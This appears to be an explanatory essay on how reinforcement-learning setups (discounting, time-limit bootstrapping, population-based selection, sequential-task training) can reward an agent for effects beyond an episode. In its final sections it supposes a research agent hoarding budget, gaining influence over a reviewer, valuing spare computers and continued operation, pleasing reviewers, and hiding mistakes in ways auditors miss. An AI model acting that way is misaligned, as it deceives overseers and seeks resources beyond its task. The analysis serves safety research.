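Defecting earns the agent half a point more than cooperating in the current round, whatever it did last time, but lowers its next-round reward by a full point. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 points per round, and one that always defects averages −½. With a discount factor of zero, training was supposed to optimize only the current round's reward. Each round therefore works like a one-step episode whose environment never fully resets.

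A plain policy gradient learns to defect. It reinforces each action in proportion to the current reward, which is on average half a point higher for defecting. Defecting also lowers the next round's reward by one point, but that loss enters the next update, where it affects the credit for the next action instead of the defection that caused it.

The same reasoning applies to the research agent under GRPO. Suppose it spends two days of one project improving the shared library, and all 16 attempts at the next project then start with the better library. All 16 benefit, but GRPO subtracts their average reward, so the shared gain cancels out of the advantages. Training therefore gives the two days of work no credit, and penalizes them if they hurt the first project.

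Q-learning, which estimates the reward for each action and usually takes the one with the higher estimate, was less predictable. In three of five runs, the agent cooperated about 80–90% of the time. An agent that has been cooperating usually cooperated in the previous round, so its cooperative moves mostly earn 0. During a spell of defecting, its moves mostly earn −½. The algorithm's estimates mix these situations, so cooperating can look as good as defecting even though defecting would earn more in any given round. The correlation between successive actions produces the same behaviour as foresight would, although the agent isn't looking ahead.

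*Population-based training* also led to cooperation. This method trains many copies of an agent at once and regularly replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best. Each copy learns by a policy gradient that favours defection, but copies that happen to cooperate score better because they benefit from their own earlier cooperation, so selection spreads them. Larger populations and more frequent selection made cooperation more common. When the researchers replaced the selection step with an outer policy gradient, the agents cooperated only if that gradient summed rewards over more than one round.

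Companies that train language models do something similar when they compare several versions and keep the best. If they tested eight versions of the research agent on a series of projects that share a library, they would favour the version that maintains the library, even though no update had rewarded this. One choice among eight provides at most 3 bits of information, so the selection pressure is weak unless the company repeats the selection many times.

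Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called *context swapping*, which repeatedly moves learners between copies of the environment so that each one's investments benefit another. In the dilemma, this reduced cooperation almost to the level of plain training, though cooperation still sometimes reached 20% with ten learners and selection after every round. Context swapping didn't work well in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training had produced larger shifts in users' interests. For the research agent, the simplest equivalent is to start every project from the same saved copy of the library, so that nothing carries over.

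### A deadline or an interruption?

Value estimates offer another route past the end of an episode. When an attempt reaches its time limit, the trainers can treat the limit as the real end of the task or as an interruption of something that would have continued. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, show that this choice changes what the agent learns. In the second case, the value of a state s at time t is

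$$v(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[r_{t+1}+\gamma r_{t+2}+\dots+\gamma^{T-t-1}r_T+\gamma^{T-t}v(s_T)\right]$$

The last term is the critic's prediction of the reward that would have followed the time limit T. If the task itself ends at T, that term is zero.

The term can be large. With γ = 0.99 and a steady reward at each step, an agent ten steps from the limit expects 90% of its return to come after the limit. In one of the team's tests, a simulated one-legged robot earned reward for hopping forward. After training in 200-step episodes, with the limit treated as an interruption, it could hop for at least a million steps, or two hours. When the limit counted as a real end and the time remaining was visible, the same kind of robot learned to throw itself forward at the last moment to gain a little extra distance before it fell.

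Extending the value estimate past the limit can therefore make an agent better behaved. In another of the tests, an agent that jumps into a trap gains a point immediately and then loses one at every later step. The best plan is to wait and jump on the last step if the episode ends at the limit, but never to jump if the limit is only an interruption. Similarly, a research agent that places no value on anything after day 21 has no reason to leave its files in order.

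But the extra term also gives value to anything that would be useful after the limit, including spare computers and continued operation. Trainers who cut off an unfinished project and use the critic's prediction in place of the final reward will reward the agent for being in a strong position, however it got there. They may not realize that they have lengthened the horizon, since the episodes are as short as before.

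The prediction covers only a continuation of the same run, not the next episode after a reset. The robots' training never included a step from the end of one episode to the start of another. Pardo and colleagues' method therefore gives the research agent a reason to keep its current project in good condition beyond day 21, but not to help the next project.

Resets don't have to change the agent's aim. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) argues that, in small tasks where the agent stores a separate value for each state, sending it back to the start at random times speeds up learning without changing the final policy, whereas discounting does change it. Trainers can sometimes do without terminations too. In *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic*, a continuing version of a standard robot-learning algorithm performed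 as well as the episodic version or better, after small changes to the reward functions.

### Training across tasks on purpose

Developers increasingly want agents to carry useful work from one task to the next. Voss (2026), in *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform*, reports on *No Reset*, a paper by Romain Froger and colleagues that turns two benchmarks, GAIA2 and SWE-Bench Pro, into sequences of tasks. Conversation history, memory, files and earlier actions carry over between tasks. Agents that do well on single tasks become less reliable as old context and errors accumulate. Training agents on whole sequences makes them more reliable, including on kinds of task they weren't trained on. Voss gives no figures for these gains.

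*CRONOS* (2026) tested robot-control models on four tasks in a row without a break. Models trained with and without resets between tasks did about equally well on the first task. On the second, one model succeeded 40% of the time after training without resets and 26% after training with them. For another model the figures were 33% and 18%, and the relative gap was larger by the fourth task.

This could mean that the robots learned to leave the scene tidy for later tasks. A simpler explanation is that they had practised starting from a mess. The test proposed earlier, in which one agent starts and another finishes, could distinguish between these explanations. If training taught the robots to prepare for later tasks, a robot trained without resets would make the second task easier for its partner too.

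Some language-model training is now designed to reward work in one session that helps in a later one. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) joins six purchases in the simulated shop WebShop into one episode. The browser and the conversation reset after each purchase, but the agent's files remain, and a later request may depend on something the customer said earlier. The agent can therefore be rewarded at the fifth purchase for writing a note that didn't help with the first. *Mosaic* (2026) does the same for web research with a single final reward. When the agent runs out of context, it writes a summary, and a new session continues from there. If this happens m times, the attempt consists of m + 1 sessions and m summaries, and the final reward is used to train the agent on all 2m + 1 pieces.

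These methods need the agent to optimize for later sessions, since otherwise it would have no reason to write good notes. They also remove the boundary between sessions, which would have limited the strategies that training rewards. If one episode covered ten research projects with a shared library and budget, saving money from the first project for the tenth would be an ordinary within-episode strategy, and so would building influence over a reviewer who marks all ten.

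Keeping files and history from earlier tasks can help an agent even if training never rewards it. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) tested five research agents, without further training, on sequences of tasks. When their files and history carried over, all five settled on good solutions earlier on average, though the benefit varied widely between agents and tasks. An agent that can already plan could discover this advantage while it works and act on it.

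### How far a weak signal protects

A noisy final mark offers some protection. A few hundred three-week projects are unlikely to teach an agent an intricate deception it didn't already know. The strategies that training reinforces quickly also turn up often, which makes them easier to catch. If the agent uses a strategy in half of its projects, an auditor who reads ten of them has a 99.9% chance of seeing it at least once. The auditor still has to recognize it, and the loan model's biased summaries show how innocent a trained strategy can look. A general habit of pleasing the reviewer would be even harder to spot, because it looks different every time.

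A training signal too weak to teach an agent a bad strategy is also too weak to remove one it already has. Suppose the agent brings from pre-training a tendency to hide its mistakes, and in 1% of projects this ruins work that would otherwise have had an even chance of passing. The tendency lowers the pass rate by half a percentage point, so it would take about 160,000 projects to detect the harm from the final marks. If hiding mistakes also wins over the reviewer slightly more often than it ruins the work, more training will strengthen the tendency.
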